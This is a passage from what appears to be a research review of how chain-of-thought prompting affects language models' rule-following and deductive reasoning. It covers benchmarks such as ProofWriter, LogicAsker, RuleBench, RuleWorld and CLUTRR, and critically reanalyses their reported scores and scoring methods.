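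Their deduction scores do not support the claim. ChatGPT's score with familiar names dropped by 0.6 points when they added the phrase, which is less than the standard error of the difference. Its step-by-step score was lower on five trees, higher on four and the same on one. GPT-4's score rose by 7.0 points, three times its gain with symbols, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

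The stray variable in the English rules may be another reason why ChatGPT gained nothing from the step-by-step phrase. On one tree with familiar names, the phrase lowered ChatGPT's score from 69.3% to 64.3% when the rules were in English. When the rules were in logical notation, which does not have this defect, the score went from 61.4% to 61.9%.

One printed reply shows how the defect could cause errors. Asked whether Lea is Emilia's granddaughter, the model repeated the rule with its stray variable, stated that Emilia is a parent of Alina and Alina a parent of Lea, and then concluded that the facts do not establish the relationship. It answered correctly when the prompt contained no rules. Writing out a defective rule may make a model more likely to follow it literally, but a five-point drop on a single tree is too small to prove this, and GPT-4 did better with written steps using what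 appear to be the same English rules.

### The reversal on ProofWriter

Tang and colleagues found a much larger loss from step-by-step prompting on ProofWriter, a collection of small invented sets of facts and rules in English. One example includes the fact that the cow is round and the rule that anyone round likes the squirrel, and asks whether it follows that the cow likes the squirrel. It has only seven facts and three rules, compared with 63 facts and 28 rules in the printed family tree. ProofWriter's questions differ in depth, the number of rules that a proof applies one after another. Every proof in the family trees has a depth of one, even if the rule has seven conditions.

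In one version of the test, the experimenters replaced the subjects and objects with labels, so that "The cow is round" became "The e14 is e2". The table gives ChatGPT's scores in percent. Tang and colleagues report few-shot results only for the two smallest depths.

| Wording | Prompt | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Direct | 69.1 | 62.3 | 59.4 | 52.8 |
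| Labels | Zero-shot chain of thought | 56.2 | 49.4 | 45.2 | 38.6 |
| Labels | Few-shot chain of thought | 65.8 | 58.1 | – | – |
| Ordinary words | Direct | 69.0 | 63.5 | 60.3 | 51.4 |
| Ordinary words | Zero-shot chain of thought | 51.5 | 45.8 | 40.3 | 30.9 |
| Ordinary words | Few-shot chain of thought | 62.5 | 56.7 | – | – |

The phrase lowered ChatGPT's score by 12.9 to 20.5 points at every depth and with both wordings. Several of the step-by-step scores are well below 50%, which is odd for a test where every correct answer is true or false.

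The way Tang and colleagues built and scored the test explains at least part of this. They used the open-world version of ProofWriter, in which a statement is true if the facts and rules prove it, false if they prove its opposite, and unknown if they prove neither. "The cow does not like the squirrel" is false, for example, because the rules prove that the cow does like the squirrel. Tang and colleagues removed all the questions whose answer was "Unknown", because proving that nothing follows means checking every possible derivation. They also report that ChatGPT answered "Cannot be determined" more often under the step-by-step prompts. That answer is sensible in an open-world test when the model has not found a proof, but it could never be correct once those questions were removed.

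They do not report how many replies were neither true nor false, but the scores allow a minimum estimate. If ChatGPT was right at least half the time when it did answer true or false, its score of 30.9% at depth 5 implies that at least 38% of its replies were neither.

This kind of scoring can make better reasoning look worse. A model that solves 40% of the questions and guesses the rest scores about 70%, while one that solves half and declines to answer the rest scores 50%. The direct prompt encouraged ChatGPT to guess, and the step-by-step phrase seems to have encouraged it to report that it had found no proof. The few-shot results fit this account, since the worked examples recovered most of the loss, perhaps by showing that the answer had to be true or false.

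Tang and colleagues suggest another cause, that step-by-step reasoning makes strange sentences such as "The squirrel needs the dog" more distracting. This would explain why the loss was greater with ordinary words than with labels. The two causes can't be separated using their scores alone, without knowing how many replies committed to an answer and how accurate those replies were.

The family trees have a related problem. The prompts ask for True or False but do not mention the closed-world assumption, which makes every unprovable statement false. A model that correctly finds no proof that Thomas is Claudia's grandfather, but then replies that the answer cannot be determined, gets no credit. Tang and colleagues mention that similar replies occurred in the family-tree tests. If the step-by-step phrase made such replies more common, the scores understate what the written steps contributed.

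Later models do very well on ProofWriter, even with the "Unknown" questions included. In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) tested models on 600 questions of up to depth 5, using a zero-shot prompt that asked them to reason step by step from explicit premises only. GPT-5 scored 98.6%, Claude Sonnet 4 98.4%, DeepSeek-R1 96.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 96.4%. Adding worked examples changed these scores by less than one percentage point.

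The few remaining errors can be the opposite of ChatGPT's. In one problem, the rules prove that Bob is green, and the question is whether he is white. Claude Sonnet 4 assumed that a person has only one colour and answered False, but the correct answer is Unknown because no premise rules out two colours. Wang and colleagues point out that False would be right under the closed-world assumption. In an earlier version of the paper, they described this as a general tendency of models on long problems, but the 2026 version omits this remark.

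### Single rules and long chains

If written steps help by breaking a problem into parts, they should do little for problems that have only one part. In *LogicAsker*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a test that consists mostly of such problems. They extended 34 basic laws of logic to 208 variants and wrote 25 yes-or-no questions for each. Under one of these laws, resolution, "B or C" follows from "A or B" and "not A, or C". The sentences are random combinations, such as "if it snows, then Joseph is a politician", so general knowledge doesn't help.

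The table gives accuracy in percent over all 5,200 questions, with and without the instruction to think step by step. The ChatGPT and GPT-4 versions are from 2024, newer than those in the Symbolic Tree test.

| Model | Direct | Zero-shot chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 92.1 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3 | 91.0 | 94.5 |
| Mixtral | 86.8 | 86.2 |
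| ChatGPT | 77.6 | 78.2 |

Chain-of-thought prompting produced an average gain of 0.8 points. Wan and colleagues attribute the small gain to the lack of smaller steps for chain of thought to use. Results varied more across individual laws. On questions where the conclusion does follow, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 60% to 36% for a version of resolution about everyone, and from 92% to 64% for plain resolution. On questions with an unrelated conclusion, it rose from 60% to 76% for a version of resolution about at least one person. Each of these percentages is based on only 25 questions, so a single question changes it by four points.

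Wan and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes failed because it used outside knowledge. In one problem, the premises establish that Linda is sad if and only if it is sunny, and the question is whether it follows that it is not overcast. It doesn't, because the premises leave open whether it is sunny. With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4 reasoned that sunny weather excludes overcast weather, assumed it was sunny and answered yes. With the direct prompt, it kept to the premises and correctly answered no. However, the direct reply also contains several sentences of reasoning, so this example doesn't compare answers with and without reasoning.

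Longer problems were harder for all six models. Wan and colleagues chained laws together and asked 100 questions at each length. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99% for a single inference to 76% for a chain of nine, GPT-4o's from 94% to 63%, and ChatGPT's from 80% to 44%. They do not give separate results for the two prompts at each length, so it is unclear whether written steps reduce the effect of length.

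### Written steps compared with a solver

Wang and colleagues compared chain of thought with the kind of solver Sprague and colleagues had used, which draws conclusions after the model translates the problem into formal logic. Each method had one attempt at each question. If the solver could not read the translation, the system picked an answer at random.

Solvers used to give a large advantage over chain of thought. Wang and colleagues cite a gain of 11.6 points for GPT-4 on ProofWriter with Logic-LM, an earlier system that also let the model revise its translation. In their own tests, the gain for GPT-5 was 0.06 points. All four leading models scored 100% with either method on PrOntoQA, a benchmark about invented creatures. On a set of ordering puzzles, the solver version did slightly worse than chain of thought.

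These benchmarks require at most five steps or consist of short puzzles, so they leave little room for differences. To get harder questions, Wang and colleagues generated problems that need up to 17 inference steps. A program builds the logical structure and verifies the answer, and a language model then turns the structure into a short story. The possible answers are true, false and uncertain. The results appear to come from GPT-5, whose mistakes the paper then classifies.

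| Inference steps | Chain of thought (%) | With a solver (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the decline with a retention ratio:

retention = accuracy on the longest problems ÷ accuracy on the shortest problems

Chain of thought retained 59.3 ÷ 95.3 = 62.2% of its initial accuracy, and the solver version retained 73.7 ÷ 96.0 = 76.7%. These ratios measure how much accuracy was retained, and both are higher than the accuracies on the longest problems (59.3% and 73.7%).

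The solver applies the rules without error at any length. The accuracy of the system that used it fell because the model made more mistakes in translation, such as using two names for the same property. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell mainly because of faulty inferences. Four language models acting as judges classified 169 of GPT-5's wrong answers and attributed 76% to reasoning errors, 18% to invented premises and 6% to empty or incoherent output. Reasoning errors made up 82.5% of the sampled errors on the longest problems.

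The breakdown by correct answer also bears on the ProofWriter reversal. On problems of 14 to 17 steps, chain of thought was right 94% of the time when the correct answer was "uncertain", but only 43% of the time when it was "true" and 29% when it was "false". Presumably the model tended to answer "uncertain" when it failed to find a long proof. If Wang and colleagues had removed the "uncertain" questions, as Tang and colleagues did, the score would have dropped from 59% to about 36%, so a far stronger model than ChatGPT would also have scored below 50%.

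Accuracy was also lower on problems with more rules. Chain-of-thought accuracy was 89.0% on problems with up to six rules and 65.1% on those with twelve or more, compared with 90.9% and 75.7% for the solver version. Problems with many rules may also need longer proofs, so the decline is not necessarily due to the number of rules. Irrelevant material had a smaller effect. On problems of six to nine steps, adding more irrelevant facts and rules lowered chain-of-thought accuracy from 83.0% to 77.0% and solver accuracy from 86.7% to 83.7%. Adding copies of the facts with the names changed made no consistent difference.

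Wang and colleagues regard the solver's advantage on these problems as an upper bound, since the problems began as formal logic and may suit solvers unusually well. Their selection may also favour language models in general, because they discarded any problem on which a language model disagreed with the solver. They did not test a direct prompt, so their results compare written steps with software but do not measure how much the steps improve on an immediate answer.

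A solver also depends on an accurate translation of the problem into a formal language. GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, scored 98.8% on ProofWriter with chain of thought but 45.0% with a solver. A knowledge graph with explicit rules largely avoids this problem because its facts and rules are already formal. In the family-tree test, only the question might need translating, and the conventional program made no errors.

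### Reasoning models on family trees

Comparing reasoning models with other models is another way to see what extended written reasoning adds. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which do not write a long reasoning trace by default. They generated families of 10, 20 and 40 people and listed who was whose mother, father, son or daughter. The sample prompt contains no rules, so a model has to know what words like "grandson" mean.

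The task was also larger than judging one statement. For each relation between two people, the model had to fill in a grid with a 1 for every pair in that relation and a 0 for every other pair. So and colleagues scored the grids by F1, which combines precision (the share of the pairs marked 1 that are correct) with recall (the share of the true pairs that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

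A perfect grid gets 1, and a grid with no correct pairs gets 0. An answer in the wrong format also gets 0. The table shows averages over 100 families of each size.

| Relation | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a sister | 10 | 0.516 | 0.542 | 0.803 |
| Has a sister | 20 | 0.599 | 0.529 | 0.975 |
| Has a sister | 40 | 0.667 | 0.590 | 0.893 |
| Grandson | 10 | 0.070 | 0.180 | 0.778 |
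| Grandson | 20 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.921 |
| Grandson | 40 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Aunt | 10 | 0.017 | 0.197 | 0.980 |
| Aunt | 20 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.832 |

DeepSeek-R1 was far ahead on families of 10 and 20. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got almost nothing right for grandsons and aunts, although the prompt asked them for brief reasoning steps before the grid. The comparison is therefore between models that wrote a little reasoning and one that wrote a lot, and the models also differ in their training. GPT-4o's score of 0.017 for aunts does not mean that it was worse at deduction than the 2023 GPT-4, which only had to answer True or False about one pair at a time.

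All three models scored zero on grandsons in families of 40. According to So and colleagues, the failures on large families came mostly from limits on output length, which left answers incomplete. A grid for 40 people has 1,600 entries, and DeepSeek-R1 also has to fit its reasoning trace within the limit. DeepSeek-R1 still scored 0.893 on the sister question with 40 people, which supports this explanation because that question needs only one entry per person.

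## Choosing the right rule and carrying it out

In the family-tree test, a model that has to judge whether Thomas is Claudia's grandfather can find the rule by its label, because only one rule has that relation in its head. A question like "How is Lisa related to Bob?" doesn't name a relation, so the model has to compare the bodies of the rules with the facts until one fits before it can draw a conclusion. Applying a rule therefore takes two abilities. Triggering is picking the rule that fits the case, and execution is drawing that rule's conclusion correctly.

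### One chain and three rules

Suppose a prompt contains three facts:

(Carol, motherOf, Alice)
(Lisa, sisterOf, Alice)
(Alice, motherOf, Bob)

and three rules:

1. motherOf(x, y) ∧ motherOf(y, z) → grandmotherOf(x, z)
2. sisterOf(x, y) ∧ sonOf(y, z) → daughterOf(x, z)
3. sisterOf(x, y) ∧ motherOf(y, z) → auntOf(x, z)

All three rules are true of families, but only rule 3 can be used to answer the question about Lisa and Bob. The path from Lisa to Bob is sisterOf followed by motherOf. Rule 1 fires for Carol, so it gives no information about Lisa. Rule 2 matches the first step of the path but fails at the second, since Alice is Bob's mother, not his son. Rule 3 matches both steps with x = Lisa, y = Alice and z = Bob, so it is triggered. Executing it means substituting the same binding into the head, which gives (Lisa, auntOf, Bob).

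A model makes a triggering error if it picks rule 2 and answers that Lisa is Bob's daughter, and an execution error if it picks rule 3 and answers that Bob is Lisa's aunt. A tester can reliably tell these errors apart only by knowing which rule the model used.

### RuleBench

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *Beyond Instruction Following* and built a benchmark, RuleBench, around it. They adapted six existing datasets, including CLUTRR (family stories), SALAD (harmful texts to sort into six categories) and CAIL2018 (Chinese criminal cases to match with a charge). Exactly one rule in each prompt fits the question. For CLUTRR, a program turned the chain of relations behind each story into a rule, so a story with five relations gets a rule with all five in its body. As in the Symbolic Tree test, a model never has to use the conclusion of one rule to apply another.

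Each question comes in four versions: with no rule, with the right rule alone, with the right rule and two distractors, and with the right rule and 30 distractors. The distractors are valid rules from the same dataset that don't apply to the question. Comparing the first two versions shows how much a rule helps when the model doesn't have to choose it. Comparing the later versions shows how much having to choose hurts performance.

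On most datasets, accuracy rose sharply when the models were given the right rule and fell as distractors were added. On SALAD, GPT-4o scored 47.3% with no rule, 98.6% with the right rule alone, 95.4% with two distractors and 95.2% with 30. In the same four conditions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 53.7%, 99.7%, 99.2% and 80.6%. SALAD's rules describe the offending text quite specifically, which makes the right one easy to spot.

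Choosing the right rule is much harder on CLUTRR, where the rules are long chains of similar relations. The table gives accuracy in percent from two sets of runs. Both sets include the condition with two distractors, but their scores for GPT-4 Turbo there differ by almost ten points, so it is safer to compare scores only within a set.

| Model | Set 1: right rule alone | Set 1: 2 distractors | Set 2: 2 distractors | Set 2: 30 distractors |
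|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.2 | 65.5 | 62.7 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.7 | 63.5 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.5 | 63.8 | 59.4 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.2 | 40.2 | 45.5 | 37.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 77.6 | 37.8 | 40.4 | 24.3 |

Adding two distractor rules lowered every model's score by more than 15 points. The scores with only the right rule probably overstate how well the models apply rules, because a model given a single rule can copy its conclusion without checking that the body fits the story. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have done this, as it scored 98.5% even when the experimenters replaced the rules' conclusions with random wrong relations. Copying would also explain why it beat GPT-4o with one rule but not with three.

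Sun and colleagues also found that models can learn to choose the right rule. Training on CLUTRR questions with rules attached raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy with two distractors from 40.4% to 89.5%. Training on unrelated letter-string puzzles raised it only to 42.9%.

### Why written steps did not help

Sun and colleagues tested chain of thought in two of the four versions, one giving only the right rule and the other adding two distractors. The prompts contained two demonstrations, either with or without written reasoning. In most cases, the written reasoning did not improve performance. Unprompted reasoning in the baseline is unlikely to explain this, because Ariel and colleagues found that demonstrations showing only answers discourage it.

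Sun and colleagues attribute models' difficulty in choosing rules to a lack of planning. A chain of thought goes directly from the question to the answer, whereas choosing among rules requires trying one, rejecting it and trying the next. They recommend methods with an explicit search, such as Tree of Thoughts, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning and abandons the poor ones.

Their error analysis only partly supports this explanation. They told the models to name a rule and then reason with it, in prompts with two distractors, and used rules with false conclusions so that the models couldn't rely on general knowledge instead. Triggering errors were typical on CLUTRR and CAIL2018, where a rule's conditions are long. Execution errors were typical on SALAD and on ULogic, a set of everyday inferences, where the conditions are easy to recognise but the false conclusions are confusing.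 A better search could therefore help only with CLUTRR and CAIL2018. It also couldn't help when the prompt contained only the right rule, as in half of the chain-of-thought test. In that condition there was sometimes little room for improvement; for example, GPT-4o scored 98.6% on SALAD.

The order of the steps may also matter. In one printed reply about a CLUTRR story, the model states that the third rule applies and only then goes through the family relations. If the chain-of-thought demonstrations followed the same order, the model chose a rule before writing anything that could inform the choice. Wei and colleagues found that reasoning written after the answer helped little, and the same would apply to reasoning written after the choice of a rule.

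A chain of thought can search for the right rule by comparing each rule with the facts before choosing one, but this doesn't guarantee success. ChatGPT scored 40.7% when prompted with Tang and colleagues' hand-written demonstrations, which try the possible bindings one by one.

The printed reply also shows an execution error. The question is how Susan is related to Jennifer, and the model correctly picks the third rule, which ends in "daughter". It then skips two of the eight people in the chain, stops at Susan's brother Paul, and concludes that Paul is a daughter-in-law, a relation that comes from the second rule. The error may not be entirely the model's, because the third rule does not quite match the story. In the story, Daniel is Jerry's son, but the rule requires Jerry to be Daniel's son. Gayle is Jerry's grandmother in the story and his aunt in the rule.

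### A thousand rules in the prompt

Thirty distractors are few compared with the rules in a company's policies or a legal code. In *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called RuleWorld from 4.94 million invented rules that contradict common sense, such as "If A is a tiny cat, it has 4 strong horns". A model cannot know these rules from its training, so it has to find them in the prompt.

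Some questions need a single rule. Others combine several independent questions and need up to eight rules. In a third type, the rules form a chain of up to four steps, and each conclusion is a condition for the next rule. For example, a big fox has seven "ashen frosts", and someone puts it in a celestial garden. Anyone in the garden is deeply starving, anyone deeply starving drops three "forbidden voids", and anyone who drops a void loses two ashen frosts for each one. The fox therefore has 7 − 3 × 2 = 1 ashen frost left.

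The table shows accuracy in percent with 1,000 rules in the prompt. The first figure in each cell is for rules in logical notation and the second for rules in English. DynaRule is the method Yu and colleagues propose.

| Model | One rule | Several independent rules | Chained rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0 / 83.0 | 91.2 / 86.0 | 51.3 / 64.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.0 / 80.0 | 85.9 / 91.1 | 35.3 / 46.7 |
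| GPT-5.1 | 96.0 / 100.0 | 75.8 / 76.0 | 32.0 / 28.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88.0 / 90.0 | 78.2 / 72.4 | 34.7 / 38.0 |
| DynaRule (Qwen2.5-7B) | 100.0 / 98.0 | 98.2 / 97.2 | 70.8 / 72.0 |

Each single-rule figure comes from 50 questions, so GPT-5.5's drop from 98% to 80% is a difference of nine questions. The weakness on chained rules is much too large and consistent to be chance. These models have little trouble finding one rule among a thousand, but they struggle when they have to find a new rule at each step and the right one depends on the previous step.

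To separate finding rules from using them, Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.1 only the rules that each question needed. The models scored between 74% and 90%. With 1,000 rules, they averaged between 46% and 67%, counting all eleven question subtypes equally. The extra rules thus account for a large share of the errors, but the models also made errors without them.

The printed failures include errors of both kinds. In the fox example, a model applied the first rule but skipped the rest of the chain and answered 7. In another case, it found the right rules but counted a gain of three "celestial fins" as one, so it answered 10 instead of 14. A third failure is debatable. The rule covered a creature that "gains" an eternal soul, but the creature in the question "gets" two, and the model treated the rule as not applying. Yu and colleagues count this as an error, although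 a literal reader might agree with the model.

DynaRule addresses the problem of changing rules. It stores the rules in the model's internal memory and trains the model to emit a special search token whenever it needs to select rules again. With this method, a model with only 7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on average. This fits Sun and colleagues' view that rule-following needs a search. However, unlike the commercial models, DynaRule was trained on questions about the same pool of rules. With 10,000 rules, its accuracy was 57.0% on that pool and 50.2% on new rules.

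Searching repeatedly was not enough without such training. Yu and colleagues tested the same small model with two existing methods that alternate between reasoning and looking up rules. With 10,000 rules, these methods scored 20.0% and 18.0%.

Yu and colleagues do not compare answers with and without written reasoning, so their scores measure how well strong models choose and apply rules but not the effect of a step-by-step prompt.

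### Rules and facts from memory

Real knowledge graphs don't come with a list of rules for the model to use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CHAIN-OF-KNOWLEDGE*, studied the harder case in which a model must recall both the rule and the facts from memory. They mined rules from Wikidata5m, a graph with millions of facts. A rule with two facts in its body needed at least 1,000 instances and a confidence above 0.6, and 203 rules passed. One of their examples is that people live where their employer is located.

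Zhang and colleagues then built longer rules by substitution. For example, if someone's birthplace follows from the location of their high school, and citizenship follows from birthplace, then citizenship follows from the school's location. This produced 159 rules with three facts in the body and 158 with four. They describe a confidence check only for the short rules. If two rules each hold 60% of the time and their exceptions are independent, the combined rule may hold as little as 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time.

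To prevent models from simply recalling answers, the researchers replaced all entity names with random strings. They then trained the models on texts that state the facts about these invented entities but omit the facts that the rules would derive. A typical question is "Which state may Lily live in?" To answer correctly, a model must choose a rule and recall the facts that satisfy it.

Step-by-step prompting produced very low scores here. With "Let's think step by step", Mistral 7B scored 5.6% on questions whose rules appear in the main method's training examples and 5.1% on questions with other rules. Llama 3 8B scored 7.0% on both. With six worked examples, no score exceeded 8.3%. Zhang and colleagues did not test a direct prompt, so the gain from the instruction is unknown, but it was at most seven points.

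Training on worked examples helped more, and scores rose to between 10% and 19%, depending on the model and the length of the training rules. The researchers then sorted the remaining errors by the first wrong step, in percent:

| Questions | Wrong rule | Wrong first fact | Wrong second fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules seen in training | 34.8 | 38.9 | 26.3 |
| Rules not seen in training | 63.2 | 23.3 | 13.6 |

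About two thirds of the errors were errors of fact when the rules were familiar, but nearly two thirds were errors of rule when the rules were new. The trained models tended to apply a rule they had practised even when they had no facts to support it, which Zhang and colleagues call rule overfitting.

To address this, the researchers included failed attempts in the training examples. A program picks a candidate rule, checks whether the model knows the required facts, records an error if it does not, and moves on to another rule. Each example shows at least one abandoned attempt before the correct one. For Llama 3 8B trained on the shortest rules, this raised accuracy on unfamiliar rules from 10.1% to 15.9%, and for Mistral 7B from 10.3% to 12.9%. On familiar rules it made no difference for Llama and lowered Mistral's score by three points. This is what one would expect if a written search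 mainly helps with triggering. The scores are still low, and they are somewhat inflated because the researchers tested after each of four rounds of training and reported the best result.

An earlier study asked models to recall whole paths. Lo, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *On Exploring the Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, gave models a news article and two entities from it and asked for the path in DBpedia, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia, that explains their connection in the article. For Quentin Tarantino and Christoph Waltz, the path runs through the film *Django Unchained*, which Tarantino directed and in which Waltz starred. The 120 reference paths have between two and six facts. The score is a distance from the reference path:

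distance = min(edits needed ÷ length of the reference path, 1)

A perfect path scores 0. Lo and colleagues also counted paths in the wrong format and relations that DBpedia's definitions forbid, such as a person given as a location.

| Model and prompt | Distance | Badly formed paths (%) | Invalid relations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path in DBpedia, no model | 0.43 | – | – |
| ChatGPT | 0.29 | 15 | 31 |
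| ChatGPT, "Let's think step by step" | 0.25 | 14 | 27 |
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 10 | 18 |

The shortest path is always a real path, but it scored worse than ChatGPT and GPT-4 did with these prompts, so the main difficulty is choosing the connection that the article is about. The step-by-step phrase helped ChatGPT slightly. GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT without the phrase, but Lo and colleagues did not test GPT-4 with it. The distance also penalises any path other than the single reference, even if it explains the connection equally well.

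### Family stories: reading and composing

CLUTRR adds another source of error because its facts are in prose. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024) report the most widely quoted recent scores in *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, and have since added results for GPT-5. In their method, Path-of-Thoughts, a model first lists the facts in the story, an ordinary search program finds every path between the two people in question, and then either a model or a solver works out the relation from each path. The solver uses hand-written rules, for example that a grandson's sister is a granddaughter.

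The table gives accuracy in percent on about 1,050 stories, in which the answer depends on two to ten relations.

| Model | Direct prompt | Examples with answers only | Few-shot chain of thought | Path-of-Thoughts with rules and solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 36.5 | 57.6 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.9 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 28.6 | 31.9 | 55.2 | 65.4 |
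| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 73.2 | 67.4 | 70.2 | 72.3 |

Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score by 12.1 points over the direct prompt and by 21.1 points over a prompt whose examples gave only answers. The larger gain is probably closer to the effect of written reasoning, because the direct prompt doesn't stop GPT-4o from reasoning in its reply. On a set of spatial puzzles, its replies to the direct prompt averaged 197 tokens, almost as many as the 235 it used with chain of thought.

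The effect of reasoning is clearest in GPT-5, because its effort setting changes the amount of reasoning while the model stays the same. Raising the effort from minimal to medium increased the score on the direct prompt by 44.6 points. Chain-of-thought examples raised the score by 26.6 points at minimal effort but lowered it by 3.0 at medium effort. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so 73.2% is not the limit of current systems.

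GPT-4o also composed the relation correctly more often when given only the relevant path (61.9% of the stories) than when given all the extracted facts (50.7%). Removing the irrelevant facts barely changed the solver's results (67.7% against 67.2%).

All these scores come from single runs. An answer counts as correct if any relation it names is right, which favours methods that follow several paths and may offer several answers. The solver's results also depend on how well the model lists the facts. With GPT-5 at minimal effort, an older system that used the same kind of solver but extracted facts differently scored 2.3%.

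A solver does not make mistakes when composing relations, so the errors of GPT-4o's solver version must come from misread facts, missing rules or faulty stories. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, which cites the Path-of-Thoughts scores for comparison, Mohsenvand (2026) measured how much of the difficulty comes from reading the stories. He trained a small neural component to compose relations and attached it to Qwen2.5-7B without changing the model's weights. Given the correct facts behind each story, the component answered 1,039 of 1,048 correctly (99.1%). It learned all 62 of the benchmark's composition rules, and its nine errors were on short stories for which those rules give two different answers.

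When Qwen2.5-7B read the stories, accuracy fell to 34.6%, about the same as the 33.3% the model achieved alone by reasoning step by step. It identified 88.6% of the stated relations correctly, but a story may depend on ten of them. If the errors were independent, the model would read all ten correctly about 30% of the time (0.886¹⁰). It also reported relations for 31% of the pairs whose relation the story did not state.

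Using the model's confidence in each relation raised accuracy to 56.5%, and training a new reading layer on the final answers raised it to 64.6%. This layer correctly identified between 76.5% and 79.1% of the stated relations, fewer than the language model had. It had learned to use some relation names to mean something else, and the rules happened to turn them into the right answer.

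## Correct answers and valid derivations

The reading layer that Mohsenvand trained on family stories misidentified many relations but still produced more correct answers than the language model did alone. In a written chain of thought, a model can likewise cite facts that do not exist, or apply a rule to the wrong people, and still reach the correct answer.

An answer is correct if it matches the label. A derivation is valid if every step follows from the given facts and rules or from earlier steps, and the steps together establish the answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of methods for grading chains of thought, separately tests whether each step is grounded, meaning it agrees with the question and the evidence supplied, and whether it is valid, meaning it follows from the steps before it.

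A true-or-false score depends only on the last word, and many faulty derivations end in the right one. Let v be the share of statements that a model settles with a valid derivation, and g the share of the remaining statements that it gets right anyway. Then

accuracy = v + (1 − v) × g

ChatGPT scored 55.7% on the family trees with arbitrary symbols. If it guessed whenever it had no valid derivation, and 50% of those guesses were correct, it validly derived the answer for 11% of the statements. If 55% of the guesses were correct, it did so for fewer than 2%. Correct guesses are largely not a problem in the abduction task, because its score depends on the rule and facts that the model selects.

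### The great-aunt example

Tang and colleagues print two chains of thought for the statement r14(Amelie, Jonathan), one written by a model and one by hand. In ordinary language, the statement is that Amelie is Jonathan's great-aunt. The rule is

r3(B, A) ∧ r3(B, C) ∧ r3(C, D) ∧ r3(D, E) ∧ r2(A) → r14(A, E)

where r3 means "is a parent of" and r2 means "is female". A great-aunt is thus a woman whose parent has another child, who is a grandparent of the person in question. The table shows what each chain puts in place of the five conditions.

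| Condition | Hand-written chain | Model-written chain | Actual relation in the model's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| r3(B, A) | r3(Fabian, Amelie) | r3(Amelie, Thomas) | Amelie is Thomas's sister |
| r3(B, C) | r3(Fabian, Thomas) | r3(Thomas, Jonathan) | Thomas is Jonathan's grandfather |
| r3(C, D) | r3(Thomas, Patrick) | r3(Thomas, Alina) | Thomas is Alina's grandfather |
| r3(D, E) | r3(Patrick, Jonathan) | r3(Alina, Jonathan) | Alina is Jonathan's sister |
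| r2(A) | r2(Amelie) | r2(Amelie) | Amelie is female |

All five facts in the hand-written chain are in the tree, so the binding B = Fabian, C = Thomas, D = Patrick proves the statement. Elena, Amelie's mother, would work equally well as B. The model-written chain has only one true fact, Amelie's gender.

The model-written chain also misuses the rule's variables. It sets A to Amelie and B to Thomas, so the first condition should be r3(Thomas, Amelie), but the chain reverses the names. It sets C to Jonathan, so the third condition should begin with Jonathan, but it begins with Thomas. By the end, Jonathan stands for both C and E. The chain does cite the correct facts, 50 and 56, for the last two parent conditions, but it replaces Patrick with Alina in both. The model may have found the right facts and then miscopied them.

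Both chains end in "True", which is the right answer, so a true-or-false score gives them equal credit.

### Three kinds of demonstration

Tang and colleagues used the model-written chain as one of the demonstrations in their few-shot prompts. They compared three sets of demonstrations on a single family tree, using ChatGPT and arbitrary symbols. A model wrote the first set in response to random questions. A model also wrote the second, but the experimenters tried to filter out chains with mistakes. They wrote the third by hand.

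| Demonstrations | ChatGPT's score (%) | Examples printed | Faulty derivations among them | Examples ending in "False" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, random | 55.6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Model-written, filtered | 53.6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Hand-written | 40.7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Higher scores thus go with worse reasoning. Tang and colleagues conclude that randomly generated chains suit language models better because they offer more diverse solutions.

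The printed examples give little support to this conclusion. The hand-written and random sets cover the same four statements, so they differ little in subject matter, but the random set adds a false one, that Jonathan is Leonie's grandson. Half of the test statements are also false, and the hand-written examples show how to list the possible bindings but not what to answer when none of them works. By the same estimate as for ProofWriter, at least 19% of ChatGPT's replies with the hand-written examples contained no usable answer.

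The lack of an example ending in "False" cannot be the whole explanation, because the filtered examples also all end in "True" and ChatGPT scored 53.6% with them. The hand-written chains are longer and more laborious, which may also have mattered. Adding a hand-written example in which every binding fails would have helped separate these causes.

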